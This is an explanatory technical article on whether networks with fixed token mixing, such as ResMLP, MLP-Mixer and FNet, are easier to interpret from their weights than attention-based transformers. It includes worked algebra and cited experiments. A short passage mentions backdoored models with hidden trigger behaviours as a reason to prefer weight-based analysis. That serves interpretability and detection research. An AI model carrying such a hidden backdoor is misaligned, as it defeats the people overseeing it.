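# Fixed versus Input-Dependent Token Mixing: Which Is Easier to Understand from a Model's Weights?

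## Token mixing and the idea of reading a model from its weights

Token mixing is the step in a neural network that passes information between different positions of the input. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an image model cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each coordinate of the vector is called a channel. The vectors have to affect one another because a token can be ambiguous on its own. The meaning of "bank" depends on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby, and a patch of grey fur could belong to many animals. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, mix tokens using attention, which computes for each input how much every position takes from every other. A smaller family of networks, most of them from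 2021, mixes tokens in the same proportions for every input.

The difference matters for interpretability research, which tries to find out what a trained network computes and how. The parameter file of a network with fixed mixing contains the mixing proportions, or at least the numbers that produce them, whereas a transformer's file contains only parameters for computing the proportions from each input. So one might expect a network with fixed mixing to be easier to understand from its weights (its trained parameters) without running it.

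### The table of tokens and channels

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's working state as a table X with one row per token and one column per channel. The base-size model splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, which gives 196 tokens, each with 768 channels. Channel mixing recombines the numbers within each row, so it processes each token separately. Token mixing combines information from different tokens by working within each column. MLP-Mixer has a separate block for each kind of mixing. A transformer's attention does some of both, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) after it does further channel mixing. An MLP here is two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them.

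In both kinds of network, each block adds its output to the table instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Much weight-based analysis depends on the stream being only a sum. An early layer writes to it through one matrix and a later layer reads from it through another, so multiplying the two matrices gives a "virtual weight", the strength of the direct connection between the layers, apart from some rescaling by normalisation steps. This works no matter how many layers lie in between, and it requires no input. But the product covers only connections within one token position. When the early layer writes at one position and the later layer reads at another, the connection runs through token mixing, and its strength also depends on the mixing weight between the two positions.

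### Attention and Mixer in matching notation

The mixing matrix M has one row and one column per token. The entry in row i and column j is how much of token j's vector goes into the new vector at position i. If the rows of X are the token vectors, mixing turns X into MX. For example, if there are three tokens and the third row of M is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the new third vector is 0.2 times the old first vector, plus 0.5 times the old second, plus 0.3 times the old third.

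One attention head, with its output added to the residual stream, has this form, leaving out normalisation, a scaling constant and the mask that hides later words from a language model:

$$X \;\to\; X + A(X)\,X\,W_V W_O, \qquad A(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(X W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}\right)$$

All four W's are trained matrices. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn each token into a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and the product compares every query with every key. Softmax then turns each row of results into positive shares that add up to one, which gives the mixing matrix A(X). The information passed between tokens depends on $W_V W_O$, which multiplies X from the right and so acts on each token separately, mixing only that token's channels. Elhage and colleagues call the half with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the QK circuit and the half with $W_V$ and $W_O$ the OV circuit. A full attention layer runs several heads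 in parallel and adds their outputs.

A layer of MLP-Mixer, again without normalisation, is:

$$U = X + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 X), \qquad Y = U + \sigma(U W_3)\,W_4$$

The left-hand formula is the token mixing, and its matrices multiply X from the left, as A(X) did. In the base-size model, $W_1$ maps the 196 numbers in each column to 384 intermediate numbers, and $W_2$ maps those back to 196. The same two matrices apply to all 768 channels. σ is GELU, a smooth function applied to each number separately. The right-hand formula is an ordinary channel-mixing MLP.

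Hè and Kabic (2023), in *A Unified View of Long-Sequence Models towards Modeling Million-Scale Dependencies*, clarify the contrast by dropping the residual additions and every nonlinearity. Mixer then reduces to $W^p X W^c$, where the mixing matrix $W^p$ is the product $W_2 W_1$. Attention reduces to $(X G X^{\top})\,X W_V$, where $G = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. Attention's mixing matrix therefore depends on the input X, while Mixer's does not. This simplification omits Mixer's GELU, and with the GELU included, no single stored matrix describes Mixer's token mixing exactly.

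The design in *ResMLP* (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, 2021) needs no such simplification. Apart from a rescaling of the channels, its token mixing is one linear layer, X + MX, where M is a trained 196 by 196 matrix with 38,416 coefficients per layer. Hè and Kabic also class FNet as input-independent. FNet mixes tokens with a Fourier transform, so its mixing coefficients are untrained mathematical constants.

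MLP-Mixer, an all-MLP design, came out in May 2021, and ResMLP and a similar network named FeedForward followed within days, according to the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021). Another all-MLP design, gMLP, which multiplies the mixed signal into the unmixed one, appeared the same month. The main aim was to find out whether image recognition needs attention at all, and interpretability was at most a side interest. The largest Mixer reached 87.94% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, against 88.55% for a comparable transformer, after both had trained on the same 300 million images.

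### Weights or activations

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of studying a network's internals. Activation-based analysis runs the network on chosen inputs and examines the resulting internal values. Weight-based analysis examines the parameters directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from weights alone to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

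The main attraction of studying a model's weights is that they cover inputs nobody has tested. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that involves features, which are directions in the network's vector space that represent recognisable properties. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature is ever inactive when the Polish surname feature is active. Repeating the experiment on a thousand sentences gives only an average over those thousand.

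Their method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to give the same outputs while using few features at a time. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation, which changes with the input, multiplied by a constant. The constant is the dot product of the vector that the earlier feature writes and the vector that the later one reads. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, they also took the dot product of the feature's reading vector with the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens included "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This identifies a feature for surnames, mostly Polish, without a search through example sentences, although the transcoder itself had to be trained on text first. Much of what is called weight-based analysis likewise depends on data as well as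 weights.

Coverage matters most when a behaviour is rare or someone has hidden it. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Weight Oracles* (2026) argues that activation-based methods cannot detect hidden behaviours unless the analyst knows which inputs to probe. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue that popular methods for extracting features from activations show which features are present but not how the weights build them. They add that the approximations usually used to explain this have weak guarantees of generalisation.

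Gentile and colleagues analyzed the image half of CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a common space, from its weights, without running any images through it. They split the matrix $W_V W_O$ for each attention head in the last four layers into singular vectors, which are pairs of directions that the head reads and writes, ranked by strength. They then matched the written directions with phrases encoded by CLIP's text half. The strongest direction of one head matched a combination of "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

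Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also found a problem with this coverage in *Circuit Tracing*, when they computed virtual weights between a language model's features. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some nonzero virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together on real text. The weights between those pairs can be large and still have no effect on what the model does. To filter them out, the team either looked only at features active on a narrow task or weighted each connection by how often its two features are active together. Both methods require data as well as the model's weights.

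*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes that methods for recovering interpretable mechanisms from parameters without labels are still hard to scale to large models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that looks for a short verbal explanation of each weight and tests it on new text. Among weights that strongly affect the model's prediction error, the pipeline succeeded for up to 20–30% in transformers trained to have few nonzero weights, and for 0–3% in ordinary ones. Both kinds of transformer use attention, so fixed mixing does not explain the gap.

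### The argument for fixed mixing

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a network with fixed mixing, the routes between positions (which position takes how much from which) are parameters.
2. In attention, the network computes those routes from each input.
3. Weight-based analysis needs to know the routes before any input arrives.
4. Therefore networks with fixed mixing are easier to analyse from their weights than transformers are.

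A short calculation shows what speaks for it. Let an early component write the direction d at position j with strength z, and let a later component read along the direction e at position i. If one fixed linear mixing layer of the ResMLP kind lies between them, the signal that arrives through it is

$$z \cdot M_{ij} \cdot (d \cdot e)$$

and everything except z is in the parameter file. If an attention head lies between them, the signal is

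$$z \cdot A_{ij}(X) \cdot (d\,W_V W_O \cdot e)$$

and now two of the three factors wait for the input. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the same structure for real transformers: when a feature receives information from another token, the attention score multiplies a term that contains the OV weights.

Premises 1 and 2 are generally accepted. Liu and colleagues classify convolution and token-mixing MLPs as "static" and self-attention as "dynamic", and Hè and Kabic sort the same architectures by whether the mixing depends on the input. *Active Token Mixer* (2022) makes the same distinction but treats fixed mixing as a defect, because a network that mixes every image in the same way cannot adapt to its content. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions "conditionally".

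Fewer people claim that analyzing a model from its weights requires knowing the routes in advance. Ameisen and colleagues come closest. They want "global weights" that hold in every context, and they get a simple form of these from connections within a single position. Connections through attention also have virtual weights, but the attention pattern rescales them on every prompt. They say this makes the analysis "more complex", which is a much weaker claim than saying it is impossible. For single prompts, they avoid the problem by freezing the attention pattern, treating its values from one run as constants.

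Gentile and colleagues rely on this premise without stating it. They describe A as a router, set it aside, and analyse $W_V W_O$ because doing so gives an "input-independent understanding" of what a head can extract and write. They acknowledge in a footnote that a direction's contribution also depends on the attention scores. Their method therefore identifies what information a head can move, but not when or between which patches the head moves it.

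The whole argument is hard to find in print in one place. It is mostly implicit in how researchers work: they analyse the parts of a transformer that do not depend on the input and postpone the rest. None of them recommends a fixed mixer for the sake of analysis. Touvron and colleagues come closest when they list, as an advantage of their linear layer, that one "can still visualize" the interactions between patches. The word "still" suggests that they were glad to keep this ability after giving up attention, but they do not claim that the linear layer is easier to read than attention.

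Some authors lean towards the opposite view, that attention is easier to interpret than MLPs. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) opens with the observation that researchers can visualise attention patterns while MLP layers resist inspection. This contradicts the argument for fixed token mixing less than it seems to, because it concerns the channel-mixing MLPs inside transformers, and an attention pattern is itself an activation, obtained by running the model on an input. Liu and colleagues challenge the argument more directly. After looking at plots of the trained token-mixing weights in MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, they wrote that the interpretability of MLPs "stands far behind". They measured nothing to support this, but their judgement concerns the same matrices that the argument takes to be readable.

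The argument needs to be more precise about what "knowing the routes" means and how much "easier" fixed mixing could make a model to understand. $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is as much a stored parameter as M is, so a transformer's weights do contain the rule that produces the routes, and premise 3 holds only if knowing that rule doesn't count as knowing the routes. ResMLP also has the same kind of channel-mixing MLP as a transformer, so fixed mixing does not remove the nonlinearity inside such MLPs, which Pearce and colleagues name as a main obstacle to tracing a computation through the weights.

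## What counts as input-independent mixing

The first premise of the argument for fixed mixing is that the routes between positions are parameters. Whether a network satisfies this premise depends on what "fixed" means, because papers on these architectures use "fixed", "static" and "input-independent" for two different properties.

### Fixed parameters and fixed coefficients

The parameters of every network, including a transformer, stop changing when training ends, so this property cannot make one design easier to understand than another.

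The other property is that the coefficients connecting one token to another have the same values on every input. A mixing step has it if it takes the form

$$X \;\to\; MXW$$

where M and W are parameters or constants. Channel k of token j then contributes to channel c of token i with the coefficient $M_{ij}W_{kc}$, whatever the picture or sentence. A sum of several such terms, each with its own M and W, also qualifies, and so does an added constant. Every linear function of the table X is a sum of this kind, so the definition comes down to linearity, which is simple to check. Apart from any added constant, the output for the sum of two inputs has to equal the sum of their separate outputs.

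Only constant coefficients matter for premise 1, but writers often treat frozen parameters as equivalent. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) describes the token-mixing weights of MLP-Mixer and gMLP as "fixed after training rather than computed dynamically from the input", and contrasts them with HyperMixer, which generates its mixing weights from the input. Hè and Kabic call Mixer's mixing independent of the input because X does not appear among its parameters. But X does not appear in attention's $W_Q$ or $W_K$ either. They call attention's mixing input-dependent only because they count the score matrix, which the network computes from X, as one of its parameters.

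In *Hydra*, Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) point out that "data dependence" had no formal definition. Some authors had used it for models that apply an input-dependent gate after a fixed mixing step, and others for models that combine input-dependent operations with a convolution. Hwang and colleagues reserve the term for models that compute M itself from the input. They describe each mixing layer by a function that takes X and the trained parameters and returns M, and they call the layer data-independent if the function ignores X. *Linear-Time Online Visual Geometry Transformer with Hybrid Architecture* (2026) uses similar notation for attention and for Mamba2, a recurrent layer that carries a running summary from token to token, so input-dependent mixing is not limited to attention.

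Under this definition, mixing is input-independent if M is computed without X. But someone reading a model from its weights needs to understand the effective mixing matrix, which contains the coefficients that connect positions on a given input after activations and gates are applied. This matrix can depend on X even when M does not, as in MLP-Mixer.

### Fourier transforms, single matrices and positional attention

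FNet meets the strict definition most plainly. Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, took BERT, a transformer that reads whole passages at once, and replaced its attention with a discrete Fourier transform. For N tokens, the coefficient between positions n and k is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\,e^{-2\pi i\,nk/N}$$

which depends on the two positions and the length of the input and on nothing else. With two tokens, the first output is their sum and the second their difference, each divided by √2.

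FNet applies one such transform along the tokens and another along the channels, then keeps only the real part. If $C_1$ and $S_1$ hold the cosines and sines of the token transform, and $C_2$ and $S_2$ those of the channel transform, the result is

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[(C_1 - iS_1)\,X\,(C_2 - iS_2)\right] = C_1XC_2 - S_1XS_2$$

This has two terms of the form MXW, where each M and W is a constant matrix. *FNetAR* (2021) describes a simpler variant that transforms only along the tokens, so a single constant matrix replaces attention's coefficients $W_{ij}(x)$.

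FNet's coefficients are the same whatever the network learns, so they satisfy premise 1 but show nothing about its training. Lee-Thorp and colleagues also tested a version with a trained M and a trained W, which is exactly MXW. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it averaged 77.0, compared with 76.7 for FNet and 83.3 for BERT. A version with random, untrained matrices averaged 56.6, and one with no token mixing averaged 49.3. The choice of constant matrix therefore made a large difference, but training it added only 0.3 points over the Fourier transform.

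ResMLP has a trained M. Its layer also contains two affine steps, one before the mixing and one after, each of which multiplies every channel by a trained number and adds another. With scales α and α′ for the two steps, channel c at position i becomes

$$x_{ic} + \alpha_c\,\alpha'_c \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_{jc} + \text{constant}$$

W is thus a diagonal matrix with entries $\alpha_c\alpha'_c$, and the constant also follows from the parameters. Touvron and colleagues note that an affine step adds no computation when the network runs, because it can be merged into the adjacent linear layer. Removing the matrix M lowered the 12-layer model's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 56.5%. Not every ResMLP uses only fixed mixing, however. For machine translation, the same team built a version that fixes the mixing within each sentence but keeps attention between the output sentence and the input sentence.

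Attention itself becomes fixed mixing if its scores depend only on positions. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a content part and a position part, so that X = E + P, and write G for $W_QW_K^{\top}$. The scores then expand into four terms:

$$XGX^{\top} = EGE^{\top} + EGP^{\top} + PGE^{\top} + PGP^{\top}$$

Only the last term does not depend on the input's content. A head that used only this term would apply the same matrix, softmax($PGP^{\top}$), to every input of a given length, and anyone could compute that matrix from the weights.

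The random Synthesizer in *Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) drops queries and keys and replaces the attention scores with a matrix R that does not depend on the input, so a head computes softmax(R)XW. R starts with random values, but training normally adjusts it along with the other weights. In English-German translation, the version with a trained R scored 27.27 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 27.67 for a transformer and 23.89 for the version with R left at its random values. The softmax makes every entry of M positive and every row add up to one, so a single head can average tokens but cannot subtract one from another, as ResMLP's M can.

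Tay and colleagues also built a dense Synthesizer, in which a small MLP computes each token's row of scores from that token alone. The coefficients still change with the input, even though no tokens are compared with each other. Writers who treat the Synthesizer as one design contradict each other because each description fits only one of the two variants. Touvron and colleagues contrast ResMLP with the Synthesizer because the Synthesizer's weights depend on the data, whereas *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* lists the Synthesizer among the designs with fixed mixing.

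### The effective mixing matrix of MLP-Mixer

MLP-Mixer is the standard example of static mixing, and most descriptions of it reduce its token-mixing MLP to one matrix. Tay and colleagues write that "MLP-Mixers are Random Synthesizers" and name only the softmax and the multiple heads as key differences. Hwang and colleagues prove that Mixer mixes with a data-independent matrix, but they start the proof by describing its token mixing as a linear projection. In *Rethinking Token-Mixing MLP for MLP-based Vision Backbone* (2021), Yu, Li and colleagues call Mixer's mixing "agnostic to the input". They write out both layers of the MLP, then say they will use "token-mixing" to mean the one-matrix form in the rest of the paper.

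The usage is still current. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, first introduce Mixer as a network that mixes tokens with an MLP and later describe it as having "a static learned matrix". The difference matters for interpreting their finding that Mixer learned a parity task about ten times faster than a transformer. Each output bit in the task is the parity (odd or even) of three bits at set positions among sixteen, which suits fixed routes. But Mixer can also combine positions nonlinearly, which a single matrix cannot, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two gave it the advantage.

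All of these descriptions leave out the GELU between the two matrices. To see what it does, take one channel c and let $x_c$ be its column of the table, with one number per token. Leaving out normalisation and the residual addition, the token-mixing MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x_c)$. GELU multiplies each number h by Φ(h), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below h, so σ(h) = Φ(h)·h. Applying GELU to the vector $h = W_1x_c$ is therefore the same as multiplying it by a diagonal matrix with the entries Φ($h_1$), Φ($h_2$) and so on. Call that matrix $D_c(X)$. Then

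$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x_c) = W_2\,D_c(X)\,W_1\,x_c$$

and the effective mixing matrix for channel c is

$$M_c(X) = W_2\,D_c(X)\,W_1$$

This is exact. MLP-Mixer is static only in the sense that its parameters, including $W_1$ and $W_2$, are frozen. $D_c(X)$ changes with the input. It also differs between channels because each channel has its own column, even though all channels share $W_1$ and $W_2$. In the base-size model, $D_c$ has 384 entries for each of 768 channels, or 294,912 input-dependent numbers per layer for a single image.

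Two tokens and one channel are enough to show the effect. Replace GELU with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (3, 1), $W_1$ gives (2, −2) and ReLU leaves (2, 0). Only the first hidden unit is active, so D has the diagonal (1, 0). For the input (1, 3), $W_1$ gives (−2, 2), ReLU leaves (0, 2), and D has the diagonal (0, 1). The effective mixing matrices are

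$$M(3,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M(1,3) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the first input, token 2 affects token 1 with coefficient −1 and token 1 has no effect on token 2. On the second input, the roles are reversed. The product $W_2W_1$, which Hè and Kabic use as Mixer's mixing matrix, equals $W_1$ here and matches neither case. Applying it to (3, 1) gives (2, −2) instead of (2, 0). GELU behaves similarly but less sharply. On (3, 1), the diagonal of D is about (0.98, 0.02) and the output is about (1.95, −0.05).

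No constant matrix describes this network on every input, because the network is not linear in its input. The two matrices above are not the only way to describe the two outputs, since many different matrices send a given input to a given output. A single constant matrix, with rows (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75), sends (3, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, 3) to (0, 2), just as the network does. But it sends the sum of the two inputs, (4, 4), to (2, 2), while the network sends (4, 4) to (0, 0), because the two tokens are equal and $W_1$ computes only their differences.

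By this standard, every MLP is input-dependent, including the channel-mixing MLPs inside transformers. But fixed mixing is supposed to be easier to understand because the mixing between tokens is linear, even if the processing within each token is nonlinear. In Mixer, the mixing between tokens is also nonlinear.

The parameters still limit how the mixing can depend on the input. Each of the 384 hidden units reads one pattern across the positions (its row of $W_1$) and writes another (its column of $W_2$). Each pair of patterns forms a fixed matrix, and $M_c(X)$ is always a weighted sum of these 384 matrices, with coefficients between 0 and 1. An analyst can compute the matrices from the parameters, but has to run the network to find the coefficients. If all the hidden values stay close to zero, every coefficient is close to one half and the mixing is nearly $\tfrac{1}{2}W_2W_1$, so the one-matrix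 description is accurate up to a factor of two. Checking whether the hidden values stay that small on real images requires measuring activations.

Hayase and Karakida (2023), in *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP*, are more careful on this point. They stack the whole table into one long vector, which has 150,528 entries for the base-size Mixer. A linear token-mixing layer then becomes a very large matrix with a copy of the same block for each channel and zeros elsewhere. They keep the activation function between layers, and merge token and channel mixing into a single structured matrix only for a simplified Mixer without the activation in between. In their description, the GELU turns the identical blocks of the combined token mixing into a different block for each channel.

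That has a consequence for tracing signals. Through a ResMLP-type layer, a signal written along d and read along e arrives as $z \cdot M_{ij} \cdot (d \cdot e)$. In Mixer it arrives as

$$z \sum_c d_c\,e_c\,\bigl(M_c(X)\bigr)_{ij}$$

In Mixer, the positional part and the channel part don't separate, because each channel has its own coefficient between two positions. They do separate in an attention head, where the channel part is the same for every input, so in this respect Mixer is harder to understand from its weights than attention.

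Touvron and colleagues compared the two kinds of token mixing directly by replacing ResMLP's single matrix, which mixes tokens the same way for every input, with a two-layer MLP. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 77.3%, but computation grew by more than 40%, so they kept the single matrix as the better compromise.

### Layer normalisation

Many of these networks have a further source of input dependence. Layer normalisation takes each token's vector, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation across the channels, and then applies a trained scale and shift. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the scale and shift are parameters. Only the division depends on the input. If $s_j$ is the standard deviation at token j, a fixed mixing step that follows the normalisation has the effective coefficients

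$$\frac{M_{ij}}{s_j}$$

Suppose a row of M is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the three tokens have standard deviations 1, 2 and 1. Dividing by these gives an effective row of (0.2, 0.25, 0.3), so the largest coefficient is now the third token's, not the second's. But $s_j$ is positive and the same for every recipient of token j, so it cannot reverse a sign, make a zero coefficient nonzero, or change how token j's influence is divided among the other positions. With 196 tokens, each layer has 196 of these scale factors, shared by all channels, whereas GELU introduces 294,912 input-dependent factors in Mixer's token mixing. Mixer has both kinds of input dependence because it normalises before it mixes.

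LayerNorm's input dependence is milder, but *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes these layers as a long-standing hindrance to interpretability research because, unlike batch normalisation, they remain active when a model runs. Analysts usually work around this by freezing the scale, taking $s_j$ from a particular run and treating it as constant. The analysis of weights then depends on activations, as it does when they freeze an attention pattern.

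*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models, up to the largest, by further training. The error of direct logit attribution, a method that credits each component of a model with a share of the final scores for the next word, fell from 50% to 0%. Another method, attribution patching, did not improve, contrary to what researchers had expected. These results show how much the scaling in layer normalisation can disturb an analysis in general, but they come from transformers, so they don't show how much it disturbs an analysis of a fixed mixer.

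ResMLP avoids the problem because its affine steps use no statistics of the input. Touvron and colleagues say that leaving out attention made training stable enough to omit layer normalisation. Restoring the normalisation raised the 12-layer model's accuracy from 76.6% to 77.7%. FNet and the random Synthesizer replace only the attention inside a transformer and keep the normalisation around it. Their mixing steps are strictly fixed, but the scale of the vectors passing through them still depends on the input.

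The table below ranks the designs by how much of the effective mixing matrix remains unknown to someone who has only the weights. MLP-Mixer comes before the dense Synthesizer because Mixer's matrices are always combinations of patterns in the weights, though this order is a matter of judgement.

| Design | Mixing step, without normalisation | What the input changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResMLP | $MX$, with trained channel scales | Nothing |
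| FNet | $C_1XC_2 - S_1XS_2$ | Nothing in the mixing step; layer normalisation rescales each token |
| Random Synthesizer | softmax(R)$XW$ in each head | Nothing in the mixing step; layer normalisation rescales each token |
| MLP-Mixer | $W_2D_c(X)W_1x_c$ for each channel c | The weight of each trained pattern, separately for every channel, as well as the scale of each token |
| Dense Synthesizer | softmax(F(X))$XW$ in each head, where F is a small MLP | Every coefficient; each row depends on its own token |
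| Attention | $A(X)XW_VW_O$ in each head | Every coefficient; each row depends on comparisons with all the tokens |

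## What can be read from the weights of a fixed mixer

ResMLP is the most favorable example for the argument that fixed mixing is easier to understand, because nothing in its mixing changes with the input. If its layers only mixed tokens, the weights alone would be enough to work out everything the network does.

### Multiplying layers together

Take two layers that each apply a fixed mixing step. Layer 1 has the token matrix $M_1$ and the channel matrix $W_1$, and layer 2 has $M_2$ and $W_2$. Layer 2 receives the output of layer 1, so together they compute

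$$M_2\,(M_1XW_1)\,W_2 = (M_2M_1)\,X\,(W_1W_2)$$

which has the same form as a single layer. The token matrices collect on the left and the channel matrices on the right, so an analyst can study which positions the information comes from separately from which channels carry it.

Real networks add each layer's output to its input. Two layers then give

$$X + M_1XW_1 + M_2XW_2 + M_2M_1XW_1W_2$$

Each term corresponds to a path through the network that goes through neither layer, only layer 1, only layer 2, or both. A network with $L$ layers has $2^L$ paths, or 4,096 for 12 layers, and each path's token matrix is a product of stored matrices. An attention-only transformer expands in the same way, but its token matrices are attention patterns, which can't be computed without the input.

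Suppose there are three tokens. Layer 1 adds 0.5 times token 1 to token 2, and layer 2 adds 0.4 times token 2 to token 3. Neither layer connects token 1 to token 3, but $M_2M_1$ has the entry 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in row 3, column 1, so a fifth of token 1 reaches token 3. If the layers came in the opposite order, that entry would be zero. An analyst can find every such two-step route by multiplying matrices from the parameter file.

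In ResMLP the channel matrices are diagonal, which makes the bookkeeping easier still. If $s_{\ell c}$ is the scale that layer ℓ applies to channel c, a stack of L mixing steps multiplies column c of the table by

$$(I + s_{Lc}M_L)\cdots(I + s_{2c}M_2)(I + s_{1c}M_1)$$

apart from added constants. Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. The product adds up all the paths at once. The 12-layer model has 384 channels, so its mixing steps alone would come to 384 matrices of 196 by 196 numbers.

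However, such a network computes only linear functions, so one large matrix could do the same job. Deep linear networks are at least well understood. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that singular value decomposition describes almost completely how these networks learn hierarchies of concepts. Gentile and colleagues applied the same decomposition to attention heads.

### A Mixer as a wide, sparse MLP

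The same algebra has a second form, in which a fixed mixing step is an ordinary matrix multiplication of the stacked table, vec(X):

$$\mathrm{vec}(MXW) = (W^{\top} \otimes M)\,\mathrm{vec}(X)$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of $W^{\top}$ with that entry times the matrix M. Two steps in a row give $(W_1W_2)^{\top} \otimes (M_2M_1)$, which is also a Kronecker product.

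Hayase and Karakida used this form to show that a simplified Mixer is exactly an MLP with one neuron for every entry of the table. Most of its weights are zero. Token mixing doesn't combine different channels, so with C channels at most 1 in C of its weights can be nonzero. Channel mixing doesn't combine different positions, so with S tokens at most 1 in S of its weights can be nonzero. For the base-size Mixer, these shares are 1 in 768 and 1 in 196. Each matrix has about 22.7 billion entries if it has one row and one column for every entry of the table.

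Their evidence that the sparsity explains how Mixers behave comes from experiments. They trained MLPs after cutting most of the connections at random and compared the hidden values with those of a Mixer with 64 tokens and 64 channels. The Mixer was clearly more similar to an MLP that kept 1 connection in 64 than to one that kept them all. When they held the number of connections fixed and made the networks wider, test error fell for both Mixers and sparse MLPs.

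They also proved an inequality for a linear version of Mixer that relates the usual training penalty on large weights to a penalty that favours sparse matrices. The inequality only bounds the training objective from below, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trained Mixer has sparse M or W.

The zeros help someone reading the weights because they rule out connections on every input. But a sparse MLP is still an MLP, and ordinary MLPs aren't easy to understand even though their weights are also fixed. Hayase and Karakida also tested a Mixer whose connections they had scrambled with random permutations, and it showed similar performance trends. Sparsity therefore seems to matter more for performance than the separation of tokens and channels that the path expansion depends on.

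### Where the expansion stops

Every ResMLP layer follows its mixing step with a channel MLP, and the path expansion cannot be continued through the GELU inside it. The expansion splits a sum into separate terms, but the GELU of a sum is not the sum of the GELUs. Suppose one path brings the value 1 to a hidden unit and another brings −1. The unit receives 0 and outputs 0. Separately, the two paths would have produced about 0.84 and −0.16, which add up to 0.68. How much of the output belongs to each path therefore depends on what else reaches the unit.

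A 12-layer ResMLP has 12 of these stops. Between them the expansion still holds, and it can skip over any number of layers by following the residual stream. Let the MLP in layer ℓ write the direction d at position j with strength z, and let the MLP in a later layer k read the direction e at position i. The part of the signal that travels directly, without passing through another MLP on the way, is

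$$z\sum_c d_c\,e_c\,\bigl[(I + s_{kc}M_k)\cdots(I + s_{\ell+1,c}M_{\ell+1})\bigr]_{ij}$$

Everything except z comes from the parameters. If we ignore normalisation, such virtual weights are constant in an ordinary transformer only within a single position. In ResMLP they are constant between every pair of positions, which is the clearest advantage of fixed mixing for weight-based analysis.

It also multiplies the number of connections to examine. With 196 patches, there are 38,416 pairs of positions for each pair of features. Ameisen and colleagues found that many virtual weights join features that are never active together, and knowing the routes between positions does not help filter those out.

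Most of ResMLP's parameters are also in the channel MLPs, which do not compose in closed form. In the 12-layer model, the two matrices of each channel MLP have 1,179,648 entries in total, so the part of a layer that does compose in closed form contains only about 3% of the layer's weights.

In MLP-Mixer, the expansion stops twice per layer, because token mixing has its own GELU in addition to the one in the channel MLP. In gMLP, it also stops at the gate. If the channel MLPs were replaced with bilinear layers, which Pearce and colleagues analyse from their weights, the expansion could continue through them, but it would be more complicated.

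One theoretical result gets past a single nonlinearity. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality*, showed that training one simplified Mixer block is equivalent to a convex optimisation problem, meaning one in which any local optimum is the best possible. In the version without an activation function, the prediction is a sum over the entries of the input table:

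$$\sum_{t,k} X_{tk}\,Z^{(t,k)}$$

Each trained matrix $Z^{(t,k)}$ gives the effect of channel k at token t, much as a coefficient does in linear regression. With ReLU, each term also contains an input-dependent mask of zeros and ones, so the matrices alone no longer determine the prediction.

Sahiner and colleagues tested both versions by training single blocks to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes, using features from a pretrained gMLP. The linear Mixer block reached 78.1% accuracy, and a block with a variant of ReLU reached 80.2%. The linear block was only about two points less accurate, but the gMLP had already done much nonlinear processing. Sahiner and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

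### Filters in trained networks

Most of what researchers have reported about the weights of trained Mixers comes from plotting those weights as images. Each row of a 196 by 196 mixing matrix has one weight per image patch, so it can be drawn as a 14 by 14 image that shows where one position gets its information.

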